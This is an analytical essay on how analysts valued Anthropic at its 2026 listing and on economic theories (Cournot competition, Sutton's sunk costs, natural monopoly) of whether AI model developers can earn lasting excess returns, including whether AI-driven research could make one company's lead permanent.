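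Optimists use the same arithmetic with more favorable numbers. In *Buying the Haystack Might Not Work This Year*, Dubach relays a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could bring $9 trillion of revenue. At a 20% margin and 22 times profit, that is said to create $35 trillion of new stock-market value, of which markets had already added about $24 trillion. The inputs actually multiply to nearly $40 trillion, but the timing matters more than this discrepancy. If investors require 10% a year, $40 trillion arriving in five years is worth about $25 trillion today, close to what markets had already added. If it arrives in ten years, it is worth about $15 trillion. Dubach also points out that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz benefits from optimism about AI, because it supports the value of the firm's holdings.

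## Why do professional valuations of the same company differ so much?

Analysts who studied Anthropic around its listing valued it at between $144 billion and $1.7 trillion, though they worked from much the same accounts. Judging by their published assumptions, they disagreed mostly about how many years of fast growth to expect and what yearly return investors require, and less about whether Anthropic could hold off its rivals.

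### The published estimates

The lowest estimate comes from New Constructs, a firm that sells stock research. On 6 October it valued Anthropic at as little as $144 billion (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). In that scenario, sales grow by 20% a year from 2028 and the after-tax operating margin rises to 20% over ten years. Profit then reaches $89 billion in 2035, about what Meta earns now. The firm's analysts think open-weight models prevent Anthropic from charging enough, and they doubt it has "a viable business".

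New Constructs also calculated what would justify a $2 trillion price for Anthropic. The company would need to reach a 10% after-tax margin immediately and grow sales by 56% a year from 2028 to 2035. It would end up with $3.6 trillion in revenue and $358 billion in profit, twice what Nvidia earns today. Damodaran's assumptions led to almost the same profit, $360 billion, so he and New Constructs, a harsher critic, agree on roughly how much profit the price requires.

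In June, when the latest funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, PitchBook estimated its value at $550 billion to $875 billion in its base case, $180 billion to $290 billion in its bear case and $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion in its bull case. By October the proposed price had doubled. In PitchBook's follow-up, *Anthropic's Leaked Financials Reflect Fast Growth, but Not a $2 Trillion Valuation*, Rolfes (2026) still thought the price was higher than the reported figures could support. Rolfes was worried about fixed costs, because Anthropic had promised to spend about $518 billion on computing over roughly a decade and could not escape about 80% of it, while many of its large customers could cut their spending at any time.

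Damodaran valued the company at $1.48 trillion on 28 October, two days after it published its prospectus. According to 智通财经, a Chinese financial news site, he assumed revenue close to $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5%, a required return of 9.74%, and $1 of new investment for every $3 of added revenue. He compared the exercise to reading a kindergarten pupil's report card to decide how much to save for college. His forecasts of 2036 revenue ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best.

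Morningstar, which owns PitchBook, valued Anthropic at $1.7 trillion, or $92 a share. Khan (2026), in *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion*, expects sales to grow by 47% a year for five years. Much of that growth would come from existing customers, since the large American companies that already pay for Claude spend less than 0.1% of their budgets on it. Two days later Morningstar gave a bull case of $188 a share, or $3.4 trillion, and a bear case of $25. In the bull case Anthropic would take 12% of all spending on software and IT services by 2031, compared with 3% in the bear case. Anthropic will record about $54 billion of revenue this year if sales hold October's pace. On that basis, both cases imply total spending of a little under $5 trillion in 2031, and the $1.7 trillion base case would give Anthropic about 8% of it.

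Morningstar also rates each company's moat, a lasting advantage that lets it earn excess returns (profit beyond what investors require for their capital and risk) despite competitors. *Chasing New Frontiers* (Khan, 2026) rates Anthropic's moat "narrow", which means ten years of excess returns. The rating is based mainly on research know-how and cost advantages from long-term computing contracts. Switching costs are only beginning to strengthen the moat.

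Brightman (2026), in *Moat or Mirage?*, a paper from the investment adviser Research Affiliates, declined to name a fair value. In May the leading developers were priced at 20 to 35 times their yearly sales. Even if a third of revenue became profit, that would be 61 to 106 times earnings, and on the same assumption Anthropic's price on 3 December was about 82 times earnings. Brightman doubts that today's data can show whether buyers are getting lasting profits or a temporary lead. Suppliers such as Nvidia could raise their prices and take the developers' margin, and governments could weaken or strengthen the developers' competitive advantage. Research Affiliates sells indexes that weight companies by accounting data instead of market value, so it stands to gain when investors distrust high prices.

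| Source | Value | Revenue | Margin | Competitive position | Required return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Constructs, lowest case | $144 billion | 20% growth from 2028, about $445 billion in 2035 | 20% after tax, after ten years | No pricing power against open models | — |
| PitchBook, base case | $550–875 billion | $250–350 billion in 2030 | 30–35% left as free cash | 9.0 out of 10 for durability | 12% |
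| Damodaran | $1.48 trillion | Close to $1 trillion in 2036 | 27.5% before tax | Customer loyalty not fully tested | 9.74% |
| Morningstar, base case | $1.7 trillion | 47% growth to 2031, about $370 billion that year | — | Narrow moat, ten years of excess returns | — |
| Research Affiliates | None given | Current sales only | 33% after tax, as an illustration | Durable or temporary, undecided | — |

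### Which assumption makes the difference?

Differences of opinion about a company's moat explain little of the gap between valuations. PitchBook scored the durability of Anthropic's moat 9.0 out of 10 but valued the company at about half of what Morningstar did, even though Morningstar rated the moat only "narrow". Differences in margins don't explain much either. Damodaran's pre-tax margin of 27.5% is about 21% after tax at a 25% tax rate. New Constructs uses nearly the same after-tax margin, 20%, but Damodaran's valuation is ten times higher.

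The forecasts for the next two years are also fairly close. New Constructs puts 2027 revenue at about $100 billion in both its lowest case and its $2 trillion case. Anthropic's own forecast for 2028, $190 billion to $200 billion, is above the $160 billion in even the $2 trillion case. The disagreement is mostly about how long fast growth lasts after that. From the same start in 2027, revenue would reach about $445 billion in 2035 if it grew by 20% a year, $1.2 trillion at 36% and $3.6 trillion at 56%.

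PitchBook published enough of its inputs to test this. Its figures fit a simple formula: take the free cash flow expected in 2030 (the cash left after running costs, taxes and equipment), divide it by the required return minus the growth rate that continues forever, here 12% minus 3%, and discount the result back to 2026. Changing the inputs of the base case gives approximately these values:

| Change to PitchBook's base case | Value today |
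|---|---|
| None | $550–875 billion |
| Free cash margin ten points lower | $370–625 billion |
| Perpetual growth of 3.5% instead of 3% | $585–930 billion |
| 2030 revenue from its bull case | $0.9–1.25 trillion |
| Damodaran's 9.74% required return instead of 12% | $0.8–1.3 trillion |
| 20% growth for five more years after 2030, then 3% | $1.1–1.7 trillion |
| Five more years of growth and the 9.74% return together | $1.6–2.5 trillion |

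The extra years of growth have the largest effect of any single change. In PitchBook's base case, Anthropic's sales grow by 50% to 60% a year until 2030, and growth then drops abruptly to 3%. If sales grew by 20% a year for another five years, the value would nearly double, and the top of the range would match Morningstar's estimate. New Constructs uses 20% growth even in its lowest case. The near-doubling is somewhat overstated because the calculation leaves the cash margin unchanged, although a faster-growing company must spend more on computing. Combining the extra growth with Damodaran's lower required return is enough to justify the market price of $2.2 trillion without any improvement in the product or the margin.

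Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, suspects that the difference between a $1 trillion and a $1.5 trillion valuation comes from the analyst's choice of 3% or 3.5% for perpetual growth. In PitchBook's model, that half-point adds only 6% to the valuation. He argues more persuasively that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast them for a company with such a new and fast-changing product. He values the company at under $1 billion, without forecasting any cash flows.

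Slow growth alone can't explain New Constructs' $144 billion valuation of Anthropic. Damodaran's valuation would still be roughly $800 billion if Anthropic reached only the revenue that New Constructs forecasts. The rest of the gap probably comes from New Constructs' assumption that Anthropic will lose money for years before reaching a 20% margin. New Constructs noted that Anthropic's operating margin was minus 175% in 2025, but by the middle of 2026 it was between minus 3% and plus 8%, so assuming years of heavy losses now looks too pessimistic. The estimate is also only $12 billion above the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of September, which makes sense only if the company is going to use up most of that money.

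### A gross margin of 42% or 85%

Analysts also disagree about how profitable Anthropic is today. In Shao (2026), *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz puts its third-quarter gross margin at 85%. PitchBook estimated 44% for the second quarter, based on Anthropic's computing spending per dollar of revenue. The same method gives about 42% for the third quarter, when Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $17.0 billion.

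Both figures can be right because they include different costs. Tunguz counts only the cost of answering customers' requests, while PitchBook also counts the computing that Anthropic uses for research and for training new models. The 85% would be the better guide to future profits if Anthropic could train much less, or spread the cost of training over far more sales. But Brightman points out that a flagship model is often out of date within 12 months. As long as that continues, training is a regular cost of staying in business, and the lower figure is closer to what shareholders can expect to keep.

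### Pricing a share and valuing a business

Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, Damodaran predicted that investors would price the company rather than value it, a point he repeats in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026). To value a business, an investor forecasts the cash it will produce and discounts that cash to its present value. To price a share, an investor applies the multiple that others are paying for similar companies, which doesn't require an opinion about how the business will be doing in 2036.

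Wang's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* reported in August that Anthropic's bankers were looking at other listed companies to choose a multiple for its 2028 revenue forecast. Multiples of forecast revenue are common for young software companies, but bankers seldom look two years ahead. The companies they were considering were Palantir, which sells data software, Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, and SpaceX. Palantir traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue and the other two at 41.6 times. Applying a multiple of 41.6 to Anthropic's likely 2026 revenue of $54 billion gives $2.2 trillion, its market value at the close on 3 December. This may be a coincidence, since the multiples date from August, but it shows that a buyer could reach today's price without any view on whether Anthropic will have a moat.

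*Is Anthropic worth $2 trillion?* (Etzioni, 2026) gives readers a calculator that similarly values the company using its 2028 revenue, a profit margin and a multiple of profit. If Anthropic meets its 2028 revenue forecast and keeps 30% of revenue as profit, it would earn about $59 billion, and a $2 trillion price would be 34 times that. The average Nasdaq-100 company trades at the same multiple of last year's profit. Using this multiple still assumes a durable winner, because investors pay 34 times profit only when they expect profits to last and grow.

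Pricing works well for an investor who plans to sell soon, and it gives quick answers when forecasts are hopeless. But any mistake in the prices of the comparison companies carries over to the new one, and when their prices fall, so does its valuation. On 5 November, a week after Damodaran's valuation, the Nasdaq dropped by nearly 6%. He wrote in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (2026) that he had expected turbulence, but not so soon or so strong. Five days after the drop, Anthropic announced a price range that valued it at no more than $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion it had hoped for in September. Morningstar blamed the mood of the market and not the business. The business probably played a part too, because the results Anthropic published on 2 November showed slower growth and higher costs.

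Morningstar kept its estimate at $92 a share. It considered the shares cheap at $70 to $78 and about fairly priced when they opened above $100 on the first day. The offer price of $83 valued the company at $1.51 trillion, between Damodaran's estimate and Morningstar's. Shao reports that large investors had pushed for a price near the bottom of the bankers' range of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. So the buyers with the most bargaining power paid close to what Damodaran and Morningstar had calculated from expected cash flows, and the price moved further from those estimates once the shares were trading freely.

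### What the share price can reveal

A valuation depends on many inputs, so investors with very different beliefs can agree on the same share price. Someone who pays a price that values the company at $2.2 trillion might expect PitchBook's margins with a longer period of growth and a lower required return. Another buyer might expect Damodaran's best case of $1.5 trillion in revenue by 2036, which would raise Damodaran's estimate to roughly $2.2 trillion if value rises in proportion to revenue. A third might expect the shares to rise next month. Nobody can tell from the price how many investors hold each view.

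Anyone who bought at the 3 December price to hold for ten years, and who wants a return of about 10%, has to expect results near Damodaran's best case or something equally good. The price doesn't show how many winners they expect.

Short-term price movements are even weaker evidence of investors' long-term beliefs. Anthropic's shares rose by 64% between 25 November and 3 December. An investor could justify a rise of that size by lowering the required return by two or three percentage points, but investors probably learned little in those eight days about profits in the late 2030s. The small number of shares on the market more likely explains the rise.

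Over longer periods the price has followed the business. In January 2026 the investment firm Coatue, which holds a stake in Anthropic, gave prospective investors a projection that put Anthropic's 2026 revenue at $18 billion (Newcomer, 2026, *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030*). Anthropic had already taken in $33 billion by the end of September, and it passed Coatue's 2030 valuation about four years early. Coatue had reason to be optimistic and still badly underestimated the first year's revenue, so a rising price was sensible. It is less clear that the higher revenue justified reaching the full 2030 valuation in 2026.

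Morningstar's analysts also think that even their $3.4 trillion bull case could be too low if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, in coding and beyond, a possibility that no ordinary forecast can account for. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model research tasks, up from around 1% in March. Investors who take rapid self-improvement seriously could rationally pay far more than the base case, because a small chance of an enormous profit adds a lot to the average outcome.

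### What happened after earlier expensive listings

Shao reports that Jay Ritter, who runs the University of Florida's IPO Initiative, found that only 14 of 4,110 listings between 1980 and 2024 were priced at more than 40 times the previous year's sales, and those 14 earned lower average returns than the broader market. Anthropic would belong to this group only if all promised shares are counted. Its revenue over the four quarters to September was $35.3 billion, so the offer price valued it at about 43 times sales with those shares included and 31 times with only existing shares.

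Ritter's figures cover companies that were expensive relative to their sales, though people often quote them as if they covered very large companies. None of the 14 can have been anywhere near as large as Anthropic, since a company with $35 billion of sales and a multiple of 40 would have been worth $1.4 trillion, far more than any American listing up to 2024. The average is also imprecise because it comes from only 14 volatile shares. If their returns typically differed from the average by 100 percentage points, which is plausible over several years, the average would be uncertain by more than 50 points in either direction.

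There are almost no past listings above $1 trillion to compare with. Saudi Aramco listed at $1.7 trillion in 2019, but it was an oil producer with huge existing profits. SpaceX listed in June 2026, and its shares were about 10% above their offer price on 19 November, which is too short a time to judge. Ritter's other test for Anthropic is future profit. He told Shao that the company needs a path to at least $100 billion of yearly profit after tax to justify a valuation above $1.4 trillion. Even that figure is low, because shareholders who require a 10% annual return and have to wait ten years for the profit would need about $260 billion a year.

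## Does economic theory predict a few sellers with high profits?

A company that must earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year needs something to stop rivals from taking those profits away. The cost of developing a frontier model might do this, since few companies can afford it. According to economic theory, high development costs tend to leave a market with few sellers, but they don't by themselves give those sellers an excess return.

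### Price wars and full data centres

In 1883, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the harshest kind of price competition. Suppose two companies sell AI models that customers consider identical, and each spends $2 on computing to do one unit of work. If one charges $5, the other can charge $4.99 and take every customer. They will keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $2, where neither earns anything towards the cost of training its model. A second company that foresees this price war will not enter the market, so the fiercest competition can leave a single seller free to set its own price.

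Bertrand was criticising a theory that the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Cournot assumed that sellers choose how much to produce, and that the price then settles where buyers will take the whole amount. Each seller knows that extra output would lower the price of everything it sells, so each limits its output and the price stays above cost.

In 1983 David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed that companies that first build capacity and then compete on price can end up charging Cournot's prices. A company already at full capacity gains nothing by undercutting its rivals, because it can't serve the customers it would attract. For example, suppose buyers will pay 12 − *Q* dollars a unit when sellers provide *Q* units in total, and each unit costs $2 to supply. If each of two companies can supply 3⅓ units, both sell everything at $5.33 and neither has a reason to cut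 its price. If each could supply ten units, a price war would bring the price down to $2.

In 2026 computing power is scarce enough to make AI companies resemble Cournot's sellers, because a company that cuts its price mostly attracts customers it doesn't have the capacity to serve. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI chips used 9% of the output of one of the most advanced production processes at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, in 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that share to reach 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. According to *The Warring States Period*, a 2026 essay for investors, SpaceX charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month and Alphabet $920 million a month for spare computing capacity. A reader calculated in the comments that Alphabet was paying about $48 billion a year per gigawatt, four times the usual price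 on a five-year contract.

This protection disappears if companies build too much. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. A company that has already promised to pay for its chips saves almost nothing by leaving them idle. In a glut it would accept any price above the small cost of running one more request, and prices could fall below what the computing cost. Anthropic admits that in the past it made the opposite mistake and underestimated its computing needs.

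### Healthy margins without excess returns

Training a model is a fixed cost, which a company pays once, however much it then sells. Economists combine Cournot's theory with a fixed cost to work out how many sellers a market can support:

1. Demand is *P* = *a* − *bQ*, each unit costs *c* to supply, and each company pays a fixed cost *F*.
2. Each of *N* identical companies picks the output that earns it the most, given what the others produce. That output is (*a* − *c*) / (*b*(*N* + 1)).
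3. The price then exceeds the unit cost by (*a* − *c*) / (*N* + 1), so each company earns (*a* − *c*)² / (*b*(*N* + 1)²) before its fixed cost.
4. New companies enter as long as they can earn more than *F*. Entry stops when *N* + 1 = (*a* − *c*) / √(*bF*).

With *a* − *c* = 10, *b* = 1 and *F* = 4, *N* + 1 = 10 / 2 = 5, so four companies survive. The table uses a unit cost of $2, as in the earlier example.

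| Sellers | Price | Gross margin | Each earns before fixed cost | Each earns after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 71% | 25.00 | 21.00 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 63% | 11.11 | 7.11 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 56% | 6.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 50% | 4.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.67 | 45% | 2.78 | −1.22 |

Each of the four survivors keeps half its revenue after paying for computing and has nothing left after paying for its models. A fifth seller would lose money, so the market stays at four. A market can therefore have few sellers and healthy gross margins but no excess return. Investors still earn the return they require, because *F* includes it.

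A company in this position is worth roughly what its owners have invested in it. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing, and the public offering and the sale to partners added about $118 billion. A buyer at a $2.2 trillion valuation is therefore paying more than eight times what investors have put in. Most of that price is for excess returns, which companies in the table's four-seller market do not earn.

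Excess returns can survive in this model if the market happens to be too small for one more seller. If the fixed cost were 4.1 instead of 4, a fourth seller could not cover it, and the other three would each make a profit of 2.15, about half of what each had spent on its AI models. Investors can't rely on this, because a market only 2.5% larger would have room for the fourth seller.

A cost advantage that rivals cannot copy is a better source of profit. Suppose one of the four companies finds a way to supply a unit for $1 while the others still pay $2. One of the others can no longer cover its fixed cost and leaves. The company with the advantage then earns 6.56 after its fixed cost, and its two remaining rivals earn 1.06 each. Fewer sellers remain because of the advantage, and the leader's profit lasts only until its rivals learn to supply a unit for $1 too.

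Anthropic's recent accounts resemble the row with four sellers. Tunguz estimates that it kept 85% of its third-quarter revenue after the cost of serving customers, yet it made an operating loss. One quarter is weak evidence, though, because a growing company may be spending now on models that will serve a much larger market next year. Its current losses would then not show its position at maturity.

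### Why a larger market may not bring more sellers

In the entry model, a larger market has room for more sellers. If four times as many people want the product, *b* falls to a quarter of its value and the number of sellers rises from four to nine. With a hundred times the original number of buyers, it rises to 49. Anyone who expects AI revenue to reach trillions of dollars might therefore expect dozens of frontier companies.

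John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, explained why this often fails to happen. His explanation is based on sunk costs, meaning spending that a company cannot recover. Some sunk costs are the same for every company, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Companies choose how much to spend on others, such as research and advertising. If buyers will pay more for a better product, a company can spend more to win them, and the reward grows with the number of buyers. Its rivals then have to match the spending or lose customers. Sutton called these chosen costs endogenous because they arise from competition between the companies.

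In the same formula, if the market grows fourfold and the fixed cost also rises fourfold, from 4 to 16, *bF* is unchanged and the market still has room for only four sellers. Each sells four times as much as before but still makes no profit after covering its fixed cost.

Sutton tested the idea in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger national markets could support many more sellers of standard products such as sugar or flour. In industries where advertising swayed buyers, a few companies dominated even in the largest countries. His later work extended the argument to research spending.

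Training costs behave much as Sutton's theory requires. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training costs have grown roughly 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or more than 6,000-fold in ten years. Companies could stop at any point and sell the model they have, but they keep spending because the best customers pay for the best model and would leave for a better one. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence.

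Sutton's conclusion holds only if better quality comes mainly from spending up front. If a better product also costs much more to supply, a company cannot cheaply offer the improvement across a huge market, and weaker products keep selling because they are cheaper. AI meets this condition only partly. thomaaaskirk points out in *Unit economics vs. the singularity* that Fable, Anthropic's top public model when the essay appeared, used so much computing per task that the company introduced a new way of charging for it. Buyers with simple tasks have good reason to choose a less capable model.

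The evidence is consistent with a market where few sellers compete at the top and many compete in the middle. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number that offered the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight over three years. These eight do not all compete for the most demanding customers, because a developer can be counted for being the cheapest at a modest level of quality. Garicano and Saa-Requejo observe that Meta and xAI struggled to keep up at the top, even with almost unlimited resources.

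Sutton's argument supports the prediction of few sellers but weakens the case for high profits, because the spending that keeps newcomers out also uses up the profits. Garicano and Saa-Requejo call this an old trap for innovators and give the example of EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI reinvested its scanner revenue in staying ahead, and by 1980 it needed a rescue.

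AI revenue has sometimes outpaced this spending. thomaaaskirk dismissed the worry about training costs in 2026 because Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than all its costs. The company's operating profit in the second quarter supported this argument, but its loss in the third did not. Two quarters are too few to show which pattern will last.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly when one company can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, this means that *C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂) whenever *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ add up to *Q*. Railways are the classic example, because a second track between the same towns doubles the largest cost without adding passengers.

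The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has the same structure, since training is expensive and each answer is cheap. He added that a popular product collects more data from its users, which improves it and attracts still more users. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found fierce competition among the leading developers, but expected large economies of scale to push the market towards concentration. They also worried that companies which control chips or cloud computing would extend their power to models.

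Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review's online edition, dispute this. They offer four main reasons:

- **Training is cheap compared with demand.** Training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion. Serving ChatGPT's users costs perhaps $5 billion, and OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025.
- **Followers pay far less than leaders.** The computing needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model better than OpenAI's GPT-4 for about $5 million, against GPT-4's $100 million or more.
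- **User data matters less than it did.** Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Good practice problems matter more for this than a large number of users.
- **The products differ.** Some customers prefer Claude's manner or its code and others prefer ChatGPT, so they may keep paying for both.

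Anthropic's accounts now suggest that training is expensive relative to answering customers. If Tunguz's 85% margin is right, answering customers took about $2.6 billion of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter, which leaves about $7.3 billion for research and training. The fixed cost was then nearly three times the variable cost, whereas Goldstein and Salib's figures for OpenAI make it a fifth of the variable cost. The figures differ partly because Goldstein and Salib count a single training run, while Anthropic's figure covers everything its researchers try. But a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for the failed experiments too.

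They also argue that high fixed costs need not produce a monopoly if the first company runs out of capacity. In their example, once a ping-pong ball factory is full, a second company may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first could. The comparison works badly for AI models because a company can serve more customers by copying its trained model onto more chips without training it again, while a new competitor has to pay for its own training before it sells anything. Strictly by the definition, one company can nearly always supply the same model more cheaply than several could.

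The argument about followers is much stronger. Goldstein and Salib imagine that the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months. A few years after the first line opened, a competitor could have built another for a small fraction of the cost and undercut it. The DeepSeek comparison somewhat overstates followers' cost advantage, because the $5 million excludes the research that made the cheap training possible. Even so, companies now publish open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier, and railway monopolists never faced similar competition.

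Goldstein and Salib's argument applies to customers who need only what a leading model could do last year. The fixed cost of serving them keeps falling, so many sellers can compete. Sutton's argument applies to customers who need the most capable model available, where the fixed cost keeps rising and few companies can pay it. How much an oligopoly at the top can earn depends on how many customers keep needing the best model and how long followers take to match each improvement.

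Goldstein and Salib think that brief profits at the frontier may be the best outcome for society. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which companies innovate most when they can profit from an invention before competitors catch up. Brief profits would be worse for shareholders, because most of a young company's value comes from profits after its tenth year.

Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 to show how little profit a huge industry might make. The economy has grown by 10% a year, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion of revenue. Competition holds their margins to about 1%, as in grocery shops, so each makes $100 billion a year. At Damodaran's multiple of about 14.4 times profit, each company would be worth $1.44 trillion in 2045, or about $235 billion now to an investor who requires a 10% annual return. Even at twice the multiple,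 which a fast-growing economy might justify, its present value would be less than a quarter of Anthropic's current price. Goldstein and Salib present this as one possibility among many, and it is an extreme one, but it shows how poor a guide to a company's value revenue alone can be.

### Between customers and chipmakers

Customers or suppliers may take the profit, however many model developers there are. Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe model developers as sitting between customers who can leave at any moment and suppliers who each dominate their own layer of the industry. A business that uses a model through a programming interface sends and receives text, so it can switch developers by editing a setting. Open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge, even if the leaders tacitly stop undercutting one another. The suppliers are TSMC, three large memory-chip makers and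 Nvidia, which have long-term contracts with one another that a newcomer could not quickly match.

They note that Nvidia and TSMC ration their products instead of raising prices until demand falls, and explain this as a way to build a larger market for later. If they are right, part of the value of scarcity goes to whoever holds an allocation of chips at the contract price, which their account leaves out. SpaceX gained in this way when it rented out spare computing capacity at several times the usual rate. An AI company with good long-term contracts could also benefit while the shortage lasts, which is one of Morningstar's reasons for concluding that Anthropic has a moat.

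Anthropic has also reduced its dependence on any one chip designer. In the video it made for investors before its listing, its co-founder Tom Brown said that Claude trains and runs on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, published a transcript. Few of Anthropic's competitors can make four designers compete for their business. But TSMC manufactures chips for all four, so Anthropic still depends on its most important supplier.

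The OECD's view of competition is between those of the optimists and the pessimists. It finds that prices have fallen steeply and developers usually stay on its list of best offers for only a few months. It also calls the market highly oligopolistic and expects the risks to competition to grow. Its main concern is contestability, which means a newcomer with a better product can still win customers. This is possible in a market with only three sellers, but may not be in a market with ten if, for instance, the owners of the largest cloud services favour their own models.

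The OECD lists models that improve themselves among the dangers at the model layer, because they could let an early leader stay ahead permanently. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect developers to earn little, but treat this possibility as the extreme exception to their argument.

### Could AI that does research make a lead permanent?

AI companies already use their models to write software and run experiments. If those models become good at research, the company with the best one can develop its next model faster, then use that model to speed up development further. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people directing each step.

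Self-improvement could widen the gap between two companies' products without lengthening the leader's lead in time. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B and both follow the same path. If AI makes A's research eight times as fast, and B gets the same speed-up three months later, A is still three months ahead. But those three months now contain two years of progress at the ordinary pace, so the gap between their products is eight times as large.

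A gap of that size could change what customers will pay. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that most organisations gain little from replacing a six-month-old model, because their real difficulties are in reorganising work and getting decisions approved. They have in mind six months of progress at the pace customers have seen so far. Few businesses would be indifferent if a competitor were using a model the equivalent of four years ahead of theirs, though even a much better model would not overcome the legal and organisational obstacles that Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe.

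The leader's head start would also grow if something held its rivals back. In a footnote, thomaaaskirk suggests that Anthropic could keep its best model for internal use and build the next one with it, while rivals worked with weaker tools. That could make the market close to winner-take-all. *The Warring States Period* adds that investors and researchers would rush to a company once it showed credible signs of self-improvement, leaving the others short of money and talent.

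Mowshowitz, after reading Anthropic's prospectus closely, concludes that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", its phrase for self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's statement that Claude models write a "large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in a prospectus, so a warning about losing to rivals is weaker evidence than a forecast would be. Still, if Anthropic needs self-improvement merely to keep up, it is another cost of competing, much like Sutton's escalating research budgets. A company would gain a moat only by doing it sooner or better than its rivals.

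Most of the evidence that research has already sped up comes from the companies. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from copying short snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files. The company said it had not reached full self-improvement, but thought this could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

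Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress, because programmers write code they would once have skipped when help is easy to get, and an AI company's research also depends on ideas and on chips to test them. Morningstar's figure for the share of research tasks that Claude leads, about a quarter, is more relevant, but it doesn't measure whether Claude does those tasks better or faster than a person would have. The figures clearly point toward faster development, but we can't tell from them how much sooner the next model will arrive.

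### What could stop one company from running away

Competitors can copy a model through distillation, which means training a new model on its answers, for a fraction of the original cost. When the leading company sells access to its best model, it also sells rivals some of the material they need to catch up. It can try to detect distillation, as Anthropic did when its programming tool secretly recorded users' time zones to spot Chinese companies doing it. *The Warring States Period* counts this as a breach of customers' trust. Keeping the best model private would prevent copying more reliably, but the company would then earn nothing directly from that model and would have to fund it from sales of weaker ones.

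Knowledge also leaves with employees. Meta offered researchers at other companies pay comparable to professional athletes' to join it, and had a competitive if not leading model by mid-2026. Hiring would do less to stop one company from pulling far ahead if AI did most of the research, because the leader's advantage would then be in its models and chips rather than in employees its competitors could hire.

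Several companies are probably speeding up together. Willison noticed that AI spending per researcher jumped in late July, apparently at OpenAI, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, OpenAI also had a strong internal model, and Anthropic's advantage would be the small difference between two accelerating companies. Anthropic said in June that it would support a pause in development only if several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions. It would have less reason to mention rivals at or near the frontier if it expected to pull far ahead of them soon.

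So far the lead has moved between developers. *The Warring States Period* counts ten developers working at scale by mid-2026, five of them American. A year before writing it, the author expected high costs to concentrate the profits in OpenAI, Anthropic and a few established companies. The essay admits that this underestimated how willing investors were to finance challengers. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX can also fund repeated attempts from their other businesses. The essay concludes that without a breakthrough in self-improvement, the premium for frontier models probably won't support several companies worth trillions of dollars each.

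Governments may not let one company keep an overwhelming advantage. The United States restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable model in 2026 before allowing it back on the market, and thomaaaskirk argues that such rules slow the release of better models and give cheaper competitors time to catch up. In February President Trump also said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Nolan recounts that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September an appeals panel upheld the Department of War's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

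A much more powerful AI system would give governments a stronger reason to step in. *The Warring States Period* raises the possibility of nationalisation and mentions that OpenAI has already proposed giving the government 5% of its equity. Anthropic's shareholders could therefore be right about the technology and still receive only part of what it earns.

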